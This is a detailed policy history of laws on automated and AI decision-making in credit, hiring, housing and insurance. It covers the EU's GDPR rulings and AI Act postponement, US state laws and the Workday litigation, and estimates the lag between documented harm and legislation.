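In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on December 7, 2023, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability of repayment, and it found that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. It also found that the score affected people significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had established that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

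The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information that the regulation requires about automated decisions. The bank could not give it to her either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU also settled that Article 22 is a ban in principle rather than merely a right to object, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. It therefore also protects people who do not know that a computer has assessed them.

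Agencies can still produce credit scores under the ruling if one of the exceptions applies, and a German statute on scoring might provide one. That statute requires a recognised statistical method and forbids companies to use scores calculated exclusively from addresses. But it only regulates how companies use a score, not how an agency produces one, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough. Michalsons notes that the CJEU sent the case back for the German court to decide. The ruling may also not apply when a lender gives the score only modest weight, though the judges set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

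### The right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her credit automatically. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires, and another court asked the CJEU what the agency had to do to comply.

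According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of its February 27 judgment, a company must explain which of a person's data it used and how, clearly enough for the person to understand and challenge the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Telling the person how different data would have changed the outcome may help.

In the earlier scorecard example, the lender could tell the rejected applicant that two years in the same job would have raised their score from 64 to 116, above the 88 they needed. American lenders must give reasons for a refusal, but do not have to say what change would have led to approval.

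A company can no longer refuse an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not set a general rule against access to trade secrets.

### From rule to interpretation

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the SCHUFA case as the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The table shows how long each version of the rule had existed by then.

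| Starting point | Years to the SCHUFA ruling | Years to the explanation ruling |
|---|---|---|
| French act (January 1978) | 45.9 | 47.1 |
| Directive adopted (October 1995) | 28.1 | 29.3 |
| GDPR adopted (April 2016) | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| GDPR applied (May 2018) | 5.5 | 6.8 |

Twenty-eight years is the fairest measure of the delay at European level, because the CJEU had no European version of the rule to interpret before 1995. Most of that time passed before a suitable case reached the CJEU, which then ruled about two years and two months after the Wiesbaden court's referral. Bringing such a case required a person to find out that a score had caused the refusal, and to persist after an authority had rejected the complaint.

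Neither ruling decided whether a score was discriminatory. General discrimination law covers that question, including a 2000 EU directive against race discrimination, including disparate impact, in employment and services. In an early documented case, a Finnish tribunal ruled in March 2018 against the lender Svea Ekonomi, whose scoring system gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The tribunal relied on discrimination law, so it did not need to ask whether the decision was solely automated.

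### The AI Act

The AI Act was proposed by the European Commission in April 2021 and entered into force on August 1, 2024. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers software that only assists a human decision. If a program ranks job applicants and a recruiter seriously reviews the ranking, Article 22 probably does not apply, but the AI Act can.

The act classes certain uses as high-risk. They include selecting job applicants, managing and dismissing workers, judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list. The company that develops a high-risk system must:

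- identify and reduce its risks throughout its life;
- examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them;
- keep technical records and make the system log its operation;
- design it so that people can oversee and override it;
- assess whether it complies before putting it on the market, which developers of hiring, credit and insurance systems can do themselves.

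Companies that use these systems must also assign competent people to oversee them and tell applicants that they are using them. Lenders and life and health insurers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, but most private employers need not. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them and can complain to a public authority, but the act does not give them a right to sue for damages.

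Some practices are banned outright. The biometric bans, which have applied since February 2, 2025, cover:

- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview AI did;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation;
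- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, except in limited cases such as searching for kidnap victims or preventing a terrorist attack.

The last ban does not apply to shops. A shop that scanned customers' faces to identify suspected thieves, as Rite Aid did in the United States, would have to comply with the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data and, eventually, the duties for high-risk systems.

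### The postponement

Those duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on November 19, 2025, proposed postponing them. Parliament backed a delay in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline.

The duties for uses on the high-risk list, including hiring, credit and insurance, now take effect on December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, take effect on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The chapter containing the right to an explanation was not postponed, but that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed along with the duties.

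The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were late. The standards are meant to turn general duties into specific steps. For example, a small company that must examine its data for bias needs to know which tests are sufficient. Without standards, companies might pay for work that they later have to repeat, and countries might apply the same rule differently. Countries without a national authority could not have enforced it at all. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that national authorities' enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, but took practical effect only where a country had set up its authority.

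The delay means sixteen more months without a duty to check hiring and credit systems for bias before selling them. Discrimination law and the GDPR still apply, but they rely mostly on people to act when they suspect that something went wrong. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European AI specialists in mid-2024 and found a consensus that regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope. They describe the omnibus as deregulatory, but they conducted the survey before it was proposed. Their main finding could support either side, since enforcement requires both working authorities and a commitment to deadlines.

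The delay also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. Systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must comply at once. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they were on the market before the deadline. Late standards justify a later start, but not letting private employers and banks use untested systems indefinitely. Frequent redesigns would limit the problem for some software, though a credit score can stay in use for years with few changes.

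The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when standards and other compliance aids became available, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here*. Fixed dates let companies plan and stop the delay from continuing automatically, but legislators will face the same choice in 2027 if the standards are late again.

The omnibus immediately allowed companies to use sensitive data, such as race or health, to detect and correct bias in AI systems generally, if other data would not be enough and they follow strict safeguards. The AI Act had allowed this only for developers of high-risk systems. The change partly addresses the difficulty that began with the French restriction on recording race, but outside the high-risk duties nobody has to test for bias.

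A separate proposal from November 2025 may also change Article 22. It would widen the contract exception by making clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

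### Enactment and application

| | Solely automated decisions | High-risk AI in hiring, credit and insurance |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 1958 (credit scores, United States) | By 2018 |
| Documented harm | None behind the 1978 law, 2018 (Finland) | 2018 (Finland) |
| First bill | By 1977 (France) | 2021 (EU) |
| First national law | 1978 (France) | General laws |
| First EU law | 1995 | 2024 |
| In force | By 1980 (France), 2018 (GDPR) | August 2024, but duties apply from December 2027 |
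| First major ruling or enforcement | 2023 (SCHUFA) | None possible before December 2027 |
| Main remaining gap | Decisions with real human involvement | Systems already on the market, most other insurance |

The AI Act entered into force three years and three months after the Commission proposed it, but its high-risk duties will apply only six years and seven months after the proposal. Entry into force is therefore a poor end point for measuring the lag. From the Finnish ruling of 2018, the lag is six years to enactment and at least nine to the application of the high-risk duties. The biometric bans applied sooner, three years and nine months after the proposal.

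The French rule came forty years before the Finnish case, so its lag is minus forty years. That lag is little evidence of how well the rule protected anyone, because the rule regulated how decisions were made, not whether they were discriminatory.

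## American laws on AI in hiring, lending and housing, 2016 to 2026

The United States has no national act comparable to the European Union's act on high-risk AI, whose main duties the EU has postponed. Americans rely on a few state and city laws written for AI, and on general laws against discrimination that mostly date from the 1960s and 1970s. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that went further than any other state's, but it repealed the law in May 2026, 47 days before it was due to take effect.

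### Three early investigations

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. The reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. COMPAS had rated 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants who did not reoffend.

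Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Both sides could be right. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, a score flags 60 percent of those who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40 percent of the 500 who will not reoffend. In group B it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17 percent of the 700 who will not reoffend.

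Researchers soon proved that no imperfect score can equalise all of these measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. A law that forbids discriminatory scores without specifying a measure therefore leaves courts to choose one. In July 2016, Wisconsin's highest court let judges continue using COMPAS, provided they received written warnings about its limits.

Reuters reported the best-known hiring case in October 2018. Amazon had started building a program in 2014 that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The program was trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and it marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon corrected those faults but could not be sure there were no others, and it disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the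 tool to evaluate candidates. The case shows how such a program learns to discriminate, but nobody has identified a woman who lost a job because of it.

The strongest of the early studies concerned health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that selected patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

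The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The cost predictions were accurate for both groups, so checking only their accuracy would have missed the problem. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 18 to 47 percent. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

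The US health department issued a rule in May 2024 under the Affordable Care Act's existing ban on discrimination, so it did not need a new statute. The rule required health care organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools. They had until May 2025 to comply, five and a half years after the study.

### Tests of language models

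Many employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to read applications, instead of using a program trained on past hiring decisions, as Amazon's was. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested several leading models on résumés whose names suggested different races and sexes. In a simple test, an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. But when the prompt also included details that a real employer might supply, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of applicants, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, and the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

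Title VII also prohibits bias against white men, and the Supreme Court confirmed in June 2025 that they need no extra evidence to bring a claim. The result suggests that an employer could run a simple test for bias, find nothing, and still discriminate in practice. It applies to models from mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Other tests have found the more familiar bias against Black people. Common Cause and eight other organizations (2026), including the National Fair Housing Alliance, cite the Alliance's research, in which leading commercial language models steered Black homebuyers towards areas with less economic opportunity.

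### Illinois

Illinois passed the first state law on AI in hiring in August 2019, ten months after the Reuters report. Since January 2020, employers that use AI to analyse video interviews have had to tell applicants beforehand, explain in general terms how the software works, and obtain their consent. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days. Like the state's 2008 biometric law, the act is about consent, so an employer can comply with it while using a program that scores one group lower than another.

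An amendment in force since 2022 deals with race more directly. Employers that rely solely on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview must report to a state agency the race and ethnicity of the people they accept and reject. An employer can avoid this requirement by having a person glance at the software's choices. French lenders could get around the 1978 law in the same way.

In August 2024 Illinois went further by amending its general civil rights act. Since January 1, 2026, employers there may not use AI that has the *effect* of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. They also may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and must tell workers when they use AI for these decisions.

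Much of this repeats the *Griggs* standard in federal law, but the Illinois act also covers employers with a single worker, whom Title VII exempts. A state agency and private plaintiffs can enforce the act regardless of what federal agencies do. This has mattered more since those agencies gave disparate impact cases low priority in 2025. The act does not require employers to test their software.

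### New York City's bias audits

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have the tool tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of hiring software, credits the law with setting a precedent for regulating algorithmic hiring directly.

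The auditor calculates the ratio used in the federal four-fifths rule for each sex and racial group, but the city does not require the ratio to reach 0.8 or any other level. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with Local Law 144, although it has also given rejected applicants useful evidence for a Title VII lawsuit.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. New York City's rules cover only tools that outweigh or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or has ignored the law. Employers with bad results have the strongest reason to conclude that they are exempt.

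The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and it received two in the first two years. Applicants can hardly complain about a missing audit if they don't know that a program rejected them. When the New York State Comptroller audited the enforcement agency in December 2025, the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17.

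### California and Connecticut

California's Civil Rights Council, a state regulator, took an approach closer to Illinois's. Its rules, in force since October 1, 2025, state that the existing ban on employment discrimination covers automated decision systems. Employers must keep related records for four years, which gives applicants access to information they would otherwise lack. The rules do not require bias testing, but they give employers a reason to do it, because a court may consider whether an employer tested its system, and how well, when someone sues.

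The legislature also passed two bills on managing workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill 7, in October 2025, but signed its successor, Senate Bill 947, on September 30, 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that a federation of labour unions sponsored the successor and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

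Employers in California may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. The French law of 1978 restricted only sole reliance, but the California law also covers employers that rely primarily on software. In those cases, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the personnel file, and merely approving the software's output is not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), a summary of reporting by CNBC. The worker must also receive a written notice describing the data the system used. The law's main limits on decisions cover discipline and dismissal, so job applicants rejected by software still depend on the civil rights rules.

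Merchant (2026) writes in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that California's new AI labor laws are among the only ones in the country. The state's privacy rules on automated decisions begin to apply on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. California's privacy rules cover only businesses large enough, or with enough personal data, to fall under the state's privacy act.

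Connecticut passed Senate Bill 5 in May 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the law's first duties began on October 1. One of them requires employers that announce mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved. Workers cannot learn from this notice whether the employer discriminated in choosing whom to dismiss.

### Colorado's 2024 act

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI. *Senate Bill 24-205* covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and some other services. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a protected characteristic, so the definition included disparate impact.

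The word "unlawful" tied the definition to existing law. The main change was that companies would have had to look for discrimination before anyone sued. Developers and the companies that used their systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from it. Most companies with at least 50 employees would have had to assess each system every year and report any discrimination to the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

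Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, but asked legislators to "significantly improve" it before its effective date of February 1, 2026, as Glasser and Shah recount. He objected that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. That is true of disparate treatment law, but employment law had also regulated results since *Griggs*. His other concern, that companies would face different rules in every state, was more persuasive.

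Technology companies called the act vague and expensive to follow. Legislators could not agree on changes, and in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the act to June 30, 2026. That December, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The order singled out Colorado's act and claimed it might force AI systems to produce false results to avoid differences between groups.

That objection overstates what the act required. A company would have had to falsify a result only if an accurate one were unlawful, and disparate impact law generally lets an employer keep a test that predicts job performance. But a cautious company might adjust its scores anyway to avoid an argument in court, much as the CFPB feared lenders would.

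In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. Mills reported in October that enforcement was still suspended because of the case.

### The replacement

After two years of dispute, legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the bill and the 2024 act it replaces. The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

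The legal blog Byte Back describes the new law as far narrower than the earlier one. The table compares the main duties under both laws, using the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* for the new law.

| Duty | 2024 act (never in force) | 2026 act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Software that uses personal data and materially influences such a decision |
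| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and users | No new duty, existing law applies |
| Looking for discrimination | Risk programme and yearly assessments | None |
| Reporting it to the state | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's information for users | Included how it had tested for and reduced discrimination | Intended uses, kinds of training data, known limits and instructions |
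| Notice before a decision | Individual notice, with the system's purpose | Notice, which can be a prominent public posting |
| After a refusal | Main reasons for the decision | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role |
| Correcting data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, with a defence for companies that found and fixed violations | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

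The hiring program from the start of this history gives lower marks to applicants over fifty. The 2024 act would have required the employer to check every year for a gap between age groups. Under the 2026 act, a rejected applicant of 55 will learn within 30 days that a program influenced the decision. She can correct a wrong date in her file and may be able to have a person reconsider her application. But she will not learn how younger applicants scored, so she will still lack the statistics to show a disparate impact.

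The new law is stronger on some points. A human reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and consider the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the software's output. The law also confirms that a developer, and not just the employer, may be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws if its product influenced the decision and the customer used it as intended. Courts must divide the fault between them, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. This prevents a large software company from using its standard terms to make small employers pay for its mistakes.

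The new law's sponsors presented it as a balance between protecting applicants and limiting the burden on business. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, one of them argued that anyone refused a job or a home by automated technology deserves to know the criteria and correct mistakes, and that the law provides for this without being "onerous" for business. Correcting mistakes helps when the data are wrong, but it would not have helped the patients in Obermeyer's study, because their records were accurate and the software predicted the wrong thing.

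Those patients would mostly fall outside the law anyway, because it exempts health care providers and health plans covered by the federal medical privacy law from its main duties, except as employers. They must still give patients a general notice that they use such technology. The law also treats insurers as complying if they follow a separate Colorado statute, passed in 2021, that forbids unfair discrimination through algorithms and outside data. Colorado therefore still has a technology-specific ban on algorithmic discrimination, but only for insurance.

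Individuals cannot sue under the new law. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need the equivalent of two-fifths of an additional full-time employee. With that budget, enforcement will probably depend heavily on complaints, as it did in New York City.

The attorney general must also write rules by January 1, 2027. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) explains that the department offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which would not bind it later. The Chamber has a fair point that companies cannot prepare for rules they have not seen, although the statute's basic duties have been public since May. Consumer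 groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

### Congress since 2019

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. It would have required large companies to assess important automated systems for inaccuracy, bias and discrimination, and fix the problems they found. The sponsors introduced new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but none became law. The case is therefore censored at seven years and eight months, from the first bill to December 2026.

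Senator Edward Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024, and members of both chambers reintroduced it in December 2025. It would go further than Colorado's 2024 act. It would bar companies from making important decisions about people with algorithms that discriminate in intent or effect. Independent auditors would have to test the systems before and after companies start using them, and individuals could sue. *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that Markey included a bill against biased algorithms in a wider package in July 2026. The bill had not become law by early December.

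The federal government's attention to AI has mostly gone to areas other than hiring, lending and housing. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance. They used a language model to record which industries and risks each document mentioned, and whether it described specific measures in some detail.

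| Subject | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 282 |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 67 |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 36 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| Real estate and rental | 48 | 7% | 8 |

The researchers compared these counts with a survey of 272 experts, who gave finance and insurance the highest possible vulnerability rating for 17 of 24 risks. Finance had the largest gap between its rated vulnerability and the share of documents that mentioned it. The counts measure attention rather than legal protection, because they include bills that never passed and leave out general laws such as the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

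Hung and colleagues also note that several of the enacted documents took more than a year to pass. The slowest they mention, on a research fellowship programme at the National Weather Service, took 664 days. Even that figure would be misleading as a typical delay, because it leaves out bills that are still pending.

### Attempts to override the states

Some members of Congress have put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into writing national protections. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state and local AI laws for ten years, but exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

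A narrower version appeared in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) attributes it to Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft also required audits of the leading AI companies, but House Democrats rejected it within hours.

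GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft bill as overriding state laws related to AI development. Its effect on discrimination law would depend on how courts distinguished developing AI from using it. The Illinois ban applies to employers that use AI, so it might survive. Colorado's requirement that developers describe their training data and the known limits of their products would be at greater risk.

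In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By then, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). But by early December, Congress had enacted neither a general override nor a national ban on algorithmic discrimination. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

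A less visible proposal, Section 10509 of a bill on digital assets, would let financial firms apply for exemptions from existing rules while they test AI. In a letter of September 14, Common Cause and eight other organizations warned the Senate that the exemptions could extend to fair-lending and fair-housing law. Unlike an override of state AI laws, such an exemption could weaken the general laws that people rely on until laws on AI catch up.

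### Mobley v. Workday

Federal regulators have already used those general laws against hiring software. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. This was disparate treatment, and it was easy to prove because an applicant had submitted two applications that were identical except for the birth date, and only the one with the later date got an interview.

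Cases about discriminatory effects have taken more work. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was refused a flat in 2021 because of a score from the tenant-screening company SafeRent, despite good references. She sued, arguing that the score ignored housing vouchers, which guarantee landlords much of the rent, and so especially harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and stopped scoring voucher holders unless outside experts validated its method. In lending, the Massachusetts attorney general obtained $2.5 million in 2025 from Earnest, a student loan company, partly because its model used the average default rate of an applicant's college. The attorney general relied partly on state law, which has become more important since the 2026 change to Regulation B.

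The most important hiring case, Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software company Workday, is still undecided. Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He claims that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

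Mobley sued Workday in 2023 instead of the employers. Federal employment law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday argued that it was none of these because it only sold software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could count as an agent if employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. The seller of a program that only carries out an employer's fixed instructions, such as a spreadsheet that filters a list, would not be an agent.

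The agent theory matters because one seller's program can affect applicants to thousands of employers. Without the theory, Mobley would have had to sue more than 100 companies, each of which held only a fraction of the evidence. In May 2025 the judge allowed him to represent other applicants aged 40 or over in a provisional group claim. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections during the period covered by the claim.

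On June 22, 2026, Lin let more of the case against Workday proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California's discrimination law can apply to people outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. The plaintiffs may also argue that the software used gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

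Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, saying that its products look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. The plaintiffs still need data showing that the tools rejected protected groups disproportionately, and Workday could then defend the tools as job-related.

Few similar suits have been filed. One likely reason, according to Claims Journal, is that many applicants do not know that an employer used AI. Illinois now requires notices of AI use, and Colorado will require them from January 2027. These notices could lead to more claims under the old laws, even though the Colorado law creates no right to sue.

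### Dates of enactment and effect

| | Hiring | Lending and housing |
|---|---|---|
| First use of AI | By 2014 | By the 2010s |
| Documented harm | 2018 (Amazon's trial) | By 2022 (SafeRent lawsuit) |
| First bill | 2019 (state and federal) | 2019 (federal) |
| First state law | 2019 (Illinois, consent), 2024 (Illinois, effects) | 2024 (Colorado, repealed before it applied) |
| First national law | 1964 (general law) | 1968 and 1974 (general laws) |
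| In force | 2020 (consent), January 2026 (effects) | January 2027 (Colorado, notice and review) |
| First major enforcement | 2023 (general law) | 2024 (general law) |
| Main remaining gap | Most states, no general duty to test | Most states, no duty to test |

Job applicants in Illinois waited a little over seven years from the Reuters report until a law on discriminatory AI applied to them. In lending and housing, Colorado enacted a law fairly quickly, in 2024, but its duty to prevent discrimination never applied to any decision, and the law that replaced it has no such duty.

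## How long the lags were when the cases are put together

Congress has had bills on algorithmic discrimination before it since April 2019 and has passed none of them. A forecaster estimating when one will pass is usually safer starting with how long similar laws took, which psychologists call taking the outside view, and considering the sponsors, the lobbying and the party balance afterwards.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to explain the idea. Kahneman was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

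The 40 percent of teams that never finished matter as much as the seven to ten years the others took. If the successful teams finished at an even pace between years seven and ten, their median time was 8.5 years. With the unsuccessful teams included, it took 9.5 years for half of all teams to produce a curriculum. Forecasts of legislation can be too short for the same reason, because bills that never pass have no enactment date to look up.

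Reference class forecasting is the formal version of the outside view. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case in that distribution. Choosing the class is the hard part. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method, most of them about the cost of construction and other large projects. They warn against picking favourable cases and describe how to guard against it by first collecting a large pool, then selecting from it by stated criteria.

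### The dates side by side

The pool here is every case in the earlier sections with usable dates.

| Case | Documented harm | First state law | First national bill | National law | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life insurance priced by race | 1881 | 1884 | None dated | General law (1866) | 1970s for private contracts |
| Job tests | 1964 | 1945 (general) | 1940s (general) | 1964 (general) | 1965, test effects from 1971 |
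| Lie detectors | 1965 | 1959 | 1971 | June 1988 | December 1988 |
| Credit reports | 1968 | By 1969 | January 1969 | October 1970 | April 1971 |
| Women's credit | 1972 | By 1973 | 1972 | October 1974 | October 1975 |
| Effects of credit scores | By 1980 | General laws | 1979 (failed) | 1976 (general) | 1977 |
| Genetic tests at work | 1972 | 1975 | December 1995 | May 2008 | November 2009 |
| Data brokers | 2005 | 2018 | March 2005 | None on domestic sales | None |
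| Housing advertisements online | 2016 | General laws | General law | 1968 (general) | 1968 |
| Prices set from personal data | 2015 | 2025 | None dated | None | None |
| Face recognition errors | 2020 | 2020 | March 2019 | None | None |
| AI in hiring | 2018 | 2019 | April 2019 | General law only | None |
| AI in lending and housing | By 2022 | 2024 (repealed) | April 2019 | General laws only | None |
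| High-risk AI in the EU | 2018 | Not applicable | April 2021 | 2024 | December 2027 (duties) |

Two of the first bills were narrower than their rows in the table suggest. The 1995 genetics bill did not yet cover employment, and the March 2019 face recognition bill was about consent rather than errors.

The calculations below leave out cases where a general law already covered the practice. In those cases the lag is negative or depends on a court's interpretation, so they can't show how long a new statute takes. The calculations also leave out life insurance priced on genetic tests, because Florida's first law on it dates from 2005 or earlier and the exact year is unknown.

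### From documented harm to the first state law

Across the ten cases that have both dates, the median lag, counted in calendar years, was a year and a half. The lag was minus six years for lie detectors, zero for face recognition, one each for credit reports, women's credit and AI in hiring, and two for AI in lending and housing. It was three years each for race-based life insurance and genetic tests at work, ten for personalised prices and thirteen for data brokers.

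That median makes legislatures look quicker than they were, because it counts laws that do little about the harm. New York's law only requires sellers to disclose that they used personal data to set a price. The state laws on data brokers do little about discriminatory uses, Illinois's 2019 law on hiring is about consent, and Colorado's 2024 law never applied to anyone. If we count only laws that restrict the harm itself and have taken effect, the lag for AI in hiring becomes six years, measured to Illinois's 2024 law, and three cases still have no such law. The median doubles to three years.

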